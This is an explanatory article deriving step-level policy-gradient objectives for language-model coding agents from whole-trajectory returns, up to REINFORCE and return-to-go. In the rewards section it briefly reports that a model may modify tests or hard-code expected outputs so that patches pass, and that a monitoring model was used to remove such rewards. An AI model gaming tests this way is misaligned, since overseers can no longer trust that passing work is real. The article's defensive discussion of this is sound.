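# Step-level policy gradients for language-model agents: how the objective is derived from whole-trajectory returns

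## How a language-model agent acts in steps

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the outcome with a reward, and updating the system's parameters to make well-scored behaviour more likely. The usual form for language models is the policy-gradient method, which moves the parameters along the gradient of the expected reward. Much of the early work dealt with single replies to single prompts. A language-model agent instead carries out a task through a series of exchanges with an environment, such as a computer terminal, and often receives a reward only at the end. The objective therefore depends on the whole run, but the training code has to compute each update from the separate pieces of text that the model wrote along the way. Step-level policy gradients express the gradient of the whole-run objective in terms of those pieces.

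### The agent loop

The example here is a coding agent that Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. The agent gets a bug report and a copy of the faulty code in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage. It can run shell commands, search and edit files, and run tests. It ends the attempt with a "submit" command.

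The prompt for an untrained model includes a short example to show how this works. In the example, a bug is reported in a script that should print the first ten prime numbers. The agent creates a file, pastes the script into it and runs it. The output includes 4, 6, 8 and 9 because the loop that looks for divisors stops one number too early. The agent edits that line, runs the script again, gets a correct list and submits.

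That is six *steps*. A step is one exchange with the environment (many papers say "turn"), and the steps of a task carry the numbers $t = 0, \dots, T-1$, so here $T = 6$. At each step the model writes an *action* $a_t$: the complete text of its output, reasoning and command together. The text consists of *tokens*, words or fragments of words that the model produces one after another. The environment answers with an *observation* $o_{t+1}$, for instance the printed list or an error message. The *state* $s_t$ is everything the model reads before it writes $a_t$, which here means the instructions, the bug report and all earlier actions and observations. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model regarded as a rule for choosing actions: $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ writes $a_t$ in state $s_t$ (itself a product of token probabilities). The whole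 sequence of states and actions, from the start of the task to its end, is the *trajectory*

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}, s_T).$$

Because attempts differ in length, *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixes a maximum length $T$ and pads any attempt that ends early with empty actions and observations, so that one formula covers every attempt.

The action is the whole output rather than a single token because the environments in which these agents act execute a command only once it is complete (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025, *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*). In the text-adventure games used for training in that paper, "go south" produces a new description of the surroundings, but "go" alone does not. Likewise, in the formal model in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang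 and colleagues, 2026), the agent does not interact with the environment between the tokens of one output.

### Why the history serves as the state

The standard mathematical model for acting in sequence is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, a rule $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for how likely each next state is, and a reward function. What makes it a Markov process is that, once the present state and action are known, earlier ones make no difference to what comes next:

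$$\Pr(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \dots, s_0, a_0) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A coding agent's environment is *partially observable*: its true state includes the file system, the source code and every running process, but the agent sees only what its commands print. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that, in general, the latest observation predicts rewards and later events less well than the full record of actions and observations does. In the prime-number example, the latest observation after the second run is a list of ten primes. The list alone doesn't contain the task or any trace of the bug, and it doesn't indicate that the agent should submit next.

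The usual remedy is to take the whole history as the state. Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses "complete information state" for the full record of actions and observations together with the initial beliefs about the hidden condition. Any partially observable process becomes an ordinary Markov decision process over such states. The Markov condition then holds almost trivially because the current state already contains the past. Each new state is the old one with the last action and the new observation appended, and only the observation is left to chance.

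One might worry that the hidden condition brings the policy in by the back door. Write $z_t$ for the hidden condition at step $t$. The probability of the next observation is an average over the possibilities for $z_t$:

$$P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \sum_{z_t} \Pr(z_t \mid s_t)\, \Pr(o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The first factor, the probability of each hidden condition given the history, is the *belief state*. It does not depend on the policy, a property that *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) lists among the belief state's advantages. This is because the history already records the agent's actions, so it makes no difference how likely the policy was to take them. The rule $P$ therefore stays the same while training changes $\theta$, provided the state is the full history. If the state is a shortened history, this argument can fail.

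In classical control, the belief state often replaces the history because it does not grow. Computing it requires a model of the environment, which nobody has for an arbitrary code repository. A language model can instead read the history as text. Papers describe this setup differently, but the differences do not affect the derivation. Golubev and colleagues describe a partially observable process with a policy that reads the history, Huang and colleagues describe a Markov decision process whose state is the context, and Wang and Ammanabrolu write $s$ for what are strictly observations.

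### The probability of a trajectory

With the Markov condition in place, the probability of a trajectory splits into factors. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, give the standard form:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \underbrace{\rho_0(s_0)}_{\text{task}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \underbrace{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{model}} \; \underbrace{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{environment}}.$$

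From left to right, the factors describe a task arriving, the model writing an action, and the environment responding, with the last two repeating until the end. Only the factors $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ contain the model's parameters, $\theta$. The choice of task does not depend on $\theta$, and neither does the environment's response to a given action in a given state. For example, a Python interpreter that receives the faulty script prints the same wrong list whatever the weights of the model that sent it. In the prime-number case, every environment factor along the observed path equals 1, and the probability of the trajectory is the product of six policy factors.

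Engineers have to work to keep this independence assumption true. In a single attempt, as Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the system creates an environment, waits until it is ready, executes each action and returns the output, then resets or discards it. If files from one attempt survived into the next, the environment's responses would depend on what earlier versions of the policy had done. The assumption would also fail if the environment contained a live copy of the model under training, for example as a simulated user. Randomness in the environment doesn't invalidate the formula, but it adds noise to the reward. Golubev and colleagues ran each candidate task's tests 50 times and removed tasks whose results varied.

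The policy factor must describe the distribution from which the system actually samples. Midway through training, Golubev and colleagues upgraded their text-generation software, and the new version silently enabled filters that cut off unlikely tokens. Scores rose at first, fell after 5 to 10 training iterations, and recovered once the team restored unfiltered sampling.

### One answer or many steps

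When $T = 1$, nearly all of this structure disappears. The model reads a prompt, writes one response and receives one reward. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a degenerate decision process in which the prompt is the only state, the process always ends after the response, and the objective is the expected reward of a single response. Mathematics questions with a checkable answer have this form, as do programming tasks where the model has to write a complete patch in one go without running anything. One can still treat each token as a small action, but the environment then does nothing except append the token to the text.

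When a task takes more than one step, an agent's early actions affect which states it reaches later. Suppose that at $t = 2$, with the script in its file, the agent runs it with probability 0.8 and otherwise edits some line on a guess. Then 80% of attempts reach $t = 3$ in a state that contains the telltale wrong list, and 20% in a state that contains a guessed edit. If training raises the 0.8 to 0.95, the split at $t = 3$ becomes 95% to 5%, although the interpreter hasn't changed. The *state distribution* $d_t$, the probability of being in each state at step $t$, depends on $\theta$ through every action before $t$, even though $P$ does not depend on $\theta$. In single-answer training, the prompts come from a fixed list, so training doesn't change their distribution.

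The benefit of extra steps varies with the task. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained an 8-billion-parameter model on real software bugs under different limits. With at most 10 tool calls per attempt, training left its score at 3%. With 40 calls and about twice the context length, the trained model scored 22%, compared with 4% for the untrained model under the same limits. The longer context may account for part of that gain. In a simple text game whose shortest solution takes four steps, a smaller model's score rose from 55% to 73% when the limit increased from 6 steps to 8, and it gained less per extra step after that.

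### Rewards and the return

After each action the environment, or a program that grades the work, issues a *reward* $r_t$. The *return* is the sum over the trajectory:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t.$$

Textbook versions often multiply $r_t$ by $\gamma^t$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If an agent's only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 0.99$, a success at the hundredth step is worth about 0.37 of a success at the first. The plain sum, with $\gamma = 1$, avoids this.

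Coding agents mostly learn from a *terminal reward*, which means $r_t = 0$ at every step but the last. Golubev and colleagues give a final reward of 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise. They also add a penalty for long attempts, which goes linearly from 0 at 10 steps to $-1$ at the limit of 80. An attempt that solves the task in 45 steps therefore earns $1 - 35/70 = 0.5$, and one that fails in 45 steps earns $-0.5$. The reward is still terminal with this penalty because the grader computes it once, from the finished trajectory.

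Tests are useful for grading because they need no human judgment, but a patch can pass them without properly fixing the bug. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may modify the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. During Beam's training, another model examined the patches that had passed, and any it flagged as cheating lost their reward for correctness. A terminal reward also doesn't reflect the quality of the steps along the way. Huang and colleagues observe that an agent can call the same tool repeatedly, or try to open files that do not exist, without losing any reward as long as it recovers. Conversely, an attempt that begins with a careful script to reproduce the bug but fails because of a small final mistake gets the same zero reward as one that made no progress.

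An agent can instead receive a reward at each step. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that improves machine-learning code, a task where progress can be measured along the way. An invalid action or an error earns $-1$. A valid action that edits nothing earns 0, as does running out of memory. A successful edit earns the change in the task's metric, divided by the gap between the baseline score and the best human score. If the baseline accuracy is 0.60 and the best is 0.90, an edit that lifts accuracy from 0.70 to 0.76 earns 0.2. The rewards for successful edits add up to the trajectory's total improvement on that scale, provided nothing else changes the metric. A single invalid action or error therefore cancels the reward for improving from the baseline to the best human score. Step rewards provide information sooner, but they also determine what the return measures.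 Wang and Ammanabrolu found that denser rewards sped up training, but that performance and stability depended heavily on the algorithm.

### The objective

Training aims to make the return large on average:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

The average is over tasks, the model's random choices and any randomness in the environment. With a terminal reward of 0 or 1, $J(\theta)$ is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task drawn from the training set. Benchmarks estimate this probability for other tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Golubev and colleagues' model solved 11% in a single attempt before training, 20% after fine-tuning on its own successful attempts, and 39% after reinforcement learning.

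The parameters affect $J(\theta)$ only through $p_\theta(\tau)$, because the grader gives a trajectory the same score whichever policy produced it. For the earlier choice at $t = 2$, suppose that attempts which run the script first succeed 90% of the time and attempts which guess succeed 40%. With the original probabilities, $J = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$. Raising the probability of running the script from 0.8 to 0.95 gives $J = 0.875$. The whole gain comes from the choice at $t = 2$, but $r_2$ is zero for either action, so a training method that used only $r_2$ would miss it.

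Evaluating $J(\theta)$ exactly would mean summing over every possible trajectory, so the training system samples some instead, which can still take a lot of time and computation. Golubev and colleagues allowed up to 80 steps and 131,000 tokens of context, and each round of their training had to wait for its slowest attempt. The coding experiments in *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) allowed 300 steps and an hour per trajectory, with compression to keep the history within 128,000 tokens. Its training system can load newer weights between two steps of an attempt that is still running, so a single trajectory may come from several versions of the policy. For the agent of Liu and colleagues, whose actions include running machine-learning experiments, one trajectory takes hours. Graviet and colleagues measured the time spent in the sandbox alone, without the model's own computation, and found that 150 actions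 took between 23 and 43 seconds, depending on the type of sandbox. Over a million trajectories, that difference adds up to more than 5,000 worker-hours. The reasons for working step by step are that the environment responds once per step, outcomes arrive late, contexts grow long, and full trajectories can be slow to run.

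## Writing the expected return as a sum over steps

The objective $J(\theta)$ averages over whole trajectories, while a training system works through them one step at a time. Because the return is a sum of step rewards, the objective can also take the form of a sum over steps:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_t,\; a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[r(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

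Here $r(s,a)$ is the average reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. To get the expected return, we average $r(s,a)$ at each step over the states the agent might be in and the actions it might take there, weighted by their probabilities, and then add up these averages.

For example, an agent might have two steps to work on a failing program. In state $s_0$ it either inspects the log (reward 0) or guesses a fix (reward 0.2), each with probability 0.5. The expected reward of the second step is 0.8 after inspecting and 0.3 after guessing.

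| First action | Probability | Reward, step 0 | Expected reward, step 1 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Guess | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The trajectory calculation adds along each row, then averages the totals, which gives $J = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. The step calculation averages down each column, then adds the averages, which gives the same value, $J = 0.10 + 0.55 = 0.65$. The general proof also consists of changing the order of the sums.

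### The derivation

Start from the definition of $J$, insert the sum of rewards, and exchange the two sums:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

Now fix one step $t$. Many of the factors in $p_\theta(\tau)$ concern events after step $t$. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ does not involve those events, so they can be summed out, starting from the end. The last state $s_T$ appears only in $P(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})$, and summing that factor over all possible $s_T$ gives 1. After that, $a_{T-1}$ appears only in $\pi_\theta(a_{T-1} \mid s_{T-1})$, which also sums to 1. Continuing back to $s_{t+1}$ removes everything after step $t$ and leaves

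$$\sum_{s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t} \left[\rho_0(s_0) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)\right] \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The bracket contains everything that happened before the agent acted at step $t$. Summed over all the ways of reaching $s_t$, it is the state distribution:

$$d_t(s_t) = \sum_{s_0, a_0, \dots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}} \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

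Substituting it gives the step form:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{s} d_t(s) \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s, a).$$

Often the reward depends on what happens after the action, such as whether a script runs. In that case, we keep $s_{t+1}$ in the sum and average the reward over it, which gives $r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, r(s, a, s')$. The rest of the proof stays the same.

Liu and colleagues give this derivation in an appendix to *ML-Agent*, for an agent whose state is its history, but their version contains some errors. Their sum of rewards runs to $n$, the number of steps, but should stop at $n-1$ because there is no action $a_n$. They label the starting distribution and the transition probability with the policy, although neither depends on it, and they swap the arguments of the reward function near the end. More seriously, the last line omits the sum over $t$. As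 written, it gives the reward of a single step, which in the example is 0.10 or 0.55 instead of 0.65. It also calls the result $J_{\text{step}}$, a name that the main text uses for an average over states that an expert visited, which in general does not equal $J$.

### The state distribution, step by step

Nobody has to compute $d_t$ from the long sum, because each distribution follows from the one before:

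$$d_0(s) = \rho_0(s), \qquad d_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s} \sum_{a} d_t(s)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The first distribution is the same for every policy, as the textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but the policy affects all the later ones. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) uses the recursion as a set of Bellman flow constraints, which require the probability of being in a state at one step to equal the total probability that flows into it from the step before.

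When the state is the full history, the recursion becomes simpler. A history $s'$ contains its own past, so only one earlier state $s$ and one action $a$ can lead to it, and the double sum has a single term:

$$d_{t+1}(s') = d_t(s)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The probability of a state is then the probability of one exact sequence of events. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) also assume a deterministic environment in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, but note that background processes or simultaneous edits to a file can break this assumption. When the environment is deterministic, $d_t$ is the probability of the task times the probabilities of the agent's actions.

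To sample from $d_t$, one runs the agent up to step $t$. For a batch of complete attempts, the two forms of $J$ give the same estimate because both sum the same rewards.

In the example, the distribution $d_1$ assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two possible histories. Suppose training raises the probability of inspecting to 0.9. The first step's expected reward falls from 0.10 to 0.02, the second step's rises from 0.55 to 0.75, and $J$ rises from 0.65 to 0.77. An agent that chose its first action only to maximize immediate reward would always guess, and its expected return would be 0.5, compared with 0.8 for an agent that always inspects.

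### What the identity needs

The return has to be a sum of step rewards. It can still be discounted, since $\gamma^t$ can go inside the sum as a weight on the reward at step $t$. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) proves that discounting is equivalent, on average, to ending each attempt at a random time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the objective is the same as if every attempt had a 1% chance of ending after each step and all rewards up to that point counted in full.

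The state also has to contain what the reward depends on. Suppose the training system erases the first step from the agent's context, so that the state at step 1 is the same whether the agent inspected or guessed. The average reward in that state is 0.55 for a policy that inspects half the time and 0.75 for one that inspects 90% of the time. The formula still gives the right $J$ for each policy, but $r(s,a)$ now depends on $\theta$ as well as the task. The agent doesn't have to be able to predict its reward, however. If hidden tests determine the reward, $r(s,a)$ is an average over what those tests might contain, and that average doesn't depend on the policy as long as the state is the full history, for the same reason that the belief state doesn't.

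Finally, the states must come from the state distribution of the policy being evaluated. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that language-model training typically samples trajectories from one policy while optimising another. Without a correction, this can give a badly wrong result. In the example, the old policy inspects half the time and the new one inspects 90% of the time. Evaluating the new policy's second step on the old policy's states gives a total of $0.02 + 0.55 = 0.57$, which is lower than the old policy's return of 0.65, although the true return rose to 0.77. Liu and colleagues deliberately train on states from another policy, so their approach needs a separate justification.

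The environment does not have to be Markov if the state is the full history. In Ren and colleagues' model, each observation may depend on everything that came before it. The proof only requires that, given the past, the probabilities of the next action and of the next observation each sum to 1, which is true of any process.

### Attempts of different lengths

The sum runs to a fixed $T$, but attempts vary in length because agents stop when they submit, run out of context or hit a time limit. The usual solution is to add an *absorbing end state*. Once an attempt ends, it moves to this state, stays there with probability 1 and receives a reward of 0 at every remaining step. If half of all attempts end after 10 steps and half after 30, then $T = 30$ and $d_t$ puts probability 0.5 on the end state from $t = 10$ onwards. The later terms of the sum then count rewards only from the attempts still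 running.

One can also pool all the steps of all attempts and forget their numbers. Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that the average length then appears as a factor:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of steps}] \times \mathbb{E}_{\text{pooled steps}}[r(s, a)].$$

With an average of 20 steps and a 60% success rate, the average reward per pooled step is 0.03, and $20 \times 0.03 = 0.6$. Leaving out the average number of steps changes the objective to reward per step. An agent that solves only 45% of tasks but averages 10 steps would then score 0.045 and appear better. The last line of Liu and colleagues' appendix is missing this factor if one reads $d$ as a pooled distribution, but it is correct if $d$ is the plain sum of the $d_t$, which adds up to the expected number of steps instead of 1.

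### Terminal rewards

A terminal reward fits the identity trivially. All terms before the last are zero, and for attempts of a fixed length what remains is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s_{T-1} \sim d_{T-1},\; a_{T-1} \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(s_{T-1}, a_{T-1})\big].$$

When attempts vary in length, the reward arrives at the step where each attempt ends. If 30% of attempts succeed by submitting at step 20 and another 10% by submitting at step 40, the sum has two non-zero terms, 0.3 and 0.1, and $J = 0.4$. The terms show when successful attempts finished, but not which earlier actions made them succeed.

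This is also true when there are rewards along the way. In the inspect-or-guess task, the first step's term of 0.10 comes entirely from guessing, although inspecting is the better choice. If the grader gave the 0.2 for a guess at the end of the attempt instead, the two terms would change from 0.10 and 0.55 to 0 and 0.65, but the agent's behaviour and $J$ would stay the same. Each term measures the reward that arrives at a step, which can differ greatly from the reward that the action at that step leads to.

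### Rewards for progress

Some tasks have a measure of quality that is available all the way through, such as the accuracy of a model that the agent is improving. Write $m_t$ for its value in state $s_t$. If each step earns the change in the metric, all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (m_{t+1} - m_t) = (m_1 - m_0) + (m_2 - m_1) + \dots + (m_T - m_{T-1}) = m_T - m_0.$$

Such a sum *telescopes*. The rewards that Liu and colleagues give for successful edits telescope in this way on their scaled metric. Suppose the baseline is 0.60 and the best score is 0.90, as before, and accuracy goes from 0.60 to 0.70, drops to 0.66 and ends at 0.81. The rewards are about 0.33, $-0.13$ and 0.50. Their sum is 0.70, the total improvement of 0.21 divided by 0.30. Without penalties, the expected return is therefore the expected final scaled improvement. With penalties, the return is the scaled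 improvement minus the number of invalid actions and errors, if only successful edits change the metric.

The cancellation requires $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that gains 0.10 and loses it at the next step keeps $0.10 - 0.099 = 0.001$.

The starting value $m_0$ has no effect on training if it comes with the task. If the agent produces the starting point itself, subtracting $m_0$ rewards a bad start. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), where agents revise their answers after seeing a peer's, points out that if only improvement is rewarded, an agent that is right from the beginning and stays right receives zero. The paper instead sets each round's reward to half the improvement plus half the current score. The improvements still telescope, but the scores add up across rounds, so being right early also increases the return.

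*Potential-based shaping* looks very similar to a reward for progress but serves a different purpose. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to an existing reward, where $\Phi$ estimates how promising a state is. As *TACO* (2026) explains for tool-using agents, if $\Phi$ is zero in the terminal state, the additions sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policy can't affect this constant, so the best policies stay the same. With a reward for progress, the sum keeps the final value $m_T$, which is the objective.

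*Tev* (2026) deliberately takes the second approach. Its progress measure reaches 1 exactly when the final check passes, so every successful attempt outscores every failed one, and failed attempts still differ by how far they got. However, a policy that succeeds more often can still have a lower average score. Suppose progress starts at 0, one policy always reaches 0.7 but never passes, and another passes half the time and otherwise makes no progress. Their expected returns are 0.7 and 0.5, so the policy that never solves the task scores higher under this objective.

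In *A²TGPO* (2026), the metric is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The reward for each turn before the last is the change in that probability, and the last turn receives the outcome reward. The raw rewards therefore sum to the outcome reward plus the net change in probability before the last turn. Because the reward depends directly on $\theta$, two versions of the model can get different returns for the same trajectory.

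### Goals that are not sums

The step form uses only the probabilities of states and actions at each step. It does not account for how rewards at different steps occur together, which doesn't affect the expected sum but can matter a great deal for other objectives. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time. The expected number of successes is 1 however the steps are related. But the chance of at least one success is 0.5 if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 1 if each succeeds exactly when the other fails.

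If a user can keep the best version of an agent's program, the natural goal is the maximum score over all steps. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example with two policies that both earn 6 at the first step. At the second step, the first policy earns 12 or 0 and the second earns 9 or 7, with equal probability in each case. The expected maximum is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second, but the expected sums are 12 and 14, so adding the rewards selects the wrong policy. Averaging the second reward before taking the maximum gives 6 and 8, which also selects the wrong policy.

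Telescoping solves this problem. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) takes any function $f$ of a trajectory's scores and sets the reward at each step to the change in its value. If $F_t$ is the value of $f$ for the scores up to and including step $t$, the reward is $r_t = F_t - F_{t-1}$, with $F_{-1} = 0$, so the rewards sum to the value of $f$ for the whole trajectory. When $f$ is the maximum of non-negative scores, the reward is the amount by which the step's score exceeds the best score so far, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. The state has to include that best score. An agent that reads its full history already has it if the scores appear in the observations, but a system that shortens the history may delete it.

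The goal in *pass@k* is at least one success in $k$ attempts, so it concerns several trajectories at once. For a task that the agent solves with probability $p$, the definition in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) reduces to $1 - (1-p)^k$. Suppose one policy solves each of two tasks half the time, while another always solves the first task and never the second. Both policies have $J = 0.5$, but the first has an average pass@4 of about 0.94 and the second has 0.5, so pass@k cannot be a function of $J$.

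One could join the $k$ attempts into one long trajectory and reward only the first success. The sum would then be correct, but the reward for a success in the third attempt would depend on the first two, which the agent cannot observe. The expected reward given the agent's observations would therefore change with the policy, as it did when the system erased the first step.

Walder and Karkhanis trained a 9-billion-parameter model on single-answer mathematics problems. Optimising for at least one success in eight attempts, rather than for success in a single attempt, raised pass@8 from 37.1% to 42.6% but lowered single-attempt success from 22.2% to 20.7%.

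The telescoping method works for a risk-sensitive goal when the risk is measured within a single trajectory. For example, the Sharpe ratio divides an investment's average gain by the standard deviation of its gains. If all the gains belong to one trajectory, the ratio is a function of that trajectory, so the method works. Nägele and colleagues trained a trading agent this way and reached an average ratio of 13.3 in the training years, compared with 10.5 for a standard approximation, but the advantage disappeared in later years.

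Other goals concern how returns vary from one attempt to another. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, wanted a model to find one excellent solution to a scientific problem, even if most of its attempts were poor. They replaced the average with an *entropic* objective, which in a common scaling is

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R(\tau)}\big].$$

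A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the best attempts. With $\beta = 5$, a policy that always returns 0.5 scores 0.5, while one that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability scores about 0.86, even though both have the same expected return. The exponential turns the sum of rewards into a product, $e^{\beta r_0} e^{\beta r_1} \cdots$, so summing the average reward at each step does not give $J_\beta$.

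With a single starting state, the objective can still be replaced by an expected sum of step rewards. The logarithm does not change which policy is best, so we can drop it and use $e^{\beta R(\tau)}$ as a terminal reward. With several starting states, the objective of Yuksekgonul and colleagues averages the logarithms, and in general this replacement no longer works. Doubling the average of $e^{\beta R}$ for one state adds the same amount to the objective whether the model was doing well or badly from that state. The value of a good attempt therefore depends on the results of the policy's other attempts from the same state, which a fixed reward for each step cannot reflect.

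## From the sum over steps to the policy gradient

When the return is a sum of step rewards, the objective has the form $J(\theta) = \sum_t \sum_s d_t(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$. Both the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the state distribution $d_t$ depend on the parameters $\theta$. To improve the policy, a training system needs the gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$, the vector of derivatives of $J$ with respect to each parameter. Differentiating this sum directly requires $\nabla d_t$, which involves the environment's unknown transition probabilities. The usual derivation has five stages and avoids this problem by starting from whole trajectories and returning to steps afterwards.

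### 1. The log-derivative identity

The return of a given trajectory does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient acts only on the probabilities:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau).$$

Running the agent produces averages in which each trajectory has weight $p_\theta(\tau)$. Here the weight is $\nabla p_\theta(\tau)$, so sampled attempts can't estimate this sum as it stands. The derivative of a logarithm, $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, supplies the missing factor:

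$$\nabla p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau).$$

Substituting this *log-derivative identity* turns the gradient into an average over trajectories:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The formula does not contain the reward's derivative, so the grader can be a test suite that outputs 0 or 1. The identity requires $p_\theta(\tau) > 0$, which holds for a language model because its output layer gives every token a positive probability.

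### 2. The environment's terms disappear

The logarithm turns the product of probabilities in $p_\theta(\tau)$ into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log \rho_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The distribution of tasks and the environment's responses do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. What remains is

$$\nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

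Each term is a *score*, the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ fastest. The training system can compute it from the text the model read and wrote. The environment still affects the gradient because it helps determine which trajectories occur and their returns, but the system only needs samples of the environment's behaviour.

### 3. The return multiplies a sum of scores

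Putting the pieces together gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

To estimate this gradient, one runs the agent, adds up the scores of its actions and multiplies the total by the return. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, which Williams (1992) introduced in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a baseline, and the characteristic eligibility is the score.

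Most of Williams's paper concerns tasks with an immediate reward, but one version of the algorithm covers a network that runs for several time steps and receives a single reward at the end. Williams proved that the average update equals the learning rate times the gradient, provided all parameters share a learning rate. The theorem describes the average direction of an update and does not guarantee that training converges. The system can add up the scores during the attempt, so it needs only one running total per parameter until the reward arrives. Williams also reported that this version learned especially slowly, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over all the earlier time steps.

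In the inspect-or-guess task, let $\ell$ be the logit for inspecting, so that the agent inspects with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. At $\ell = 0$ this gives $p = 0.5$. The score of such a two-way choice, which Williams also derived, is $1-p$ for inspecting and $-p$ for guessing, so here it is $+0.5$ or $-0.5$. If the agent's behaviour at the second step stays the same, $\ell$ is the only parameter. The expected returns are 0.8 after inspecting and 0.5 after guessing, and therefore

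$$\frac{dJ}{d\ell} = 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times (-0.5) \times 0.5 = 0.2 - 0.125 = 0.075.$$

### 4. Rewards from before an action drop out

By the time the agent chooses $a_t$, it has already received $r_0, \dots, r_{t-1}$, and nothing it does now can change them. REINFORCE nevertheless multiplies the score of $a_t$ by these rewards too. They contribute nothing on average, because the average score in any state is zero:

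$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities must sum to 1, so one action can only become more likely at the expense of others. Given everything that happened up to $s_t$, an earlier reward is a fixed number, and a fixed number times an average of zero is zero. Shen and colleagues write out this argument for language models by conditioning on the history before the action. Removing the earlier rewards leaves the *return-to-go* $G_t$:

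$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\right], \qquad G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} r_k.$$

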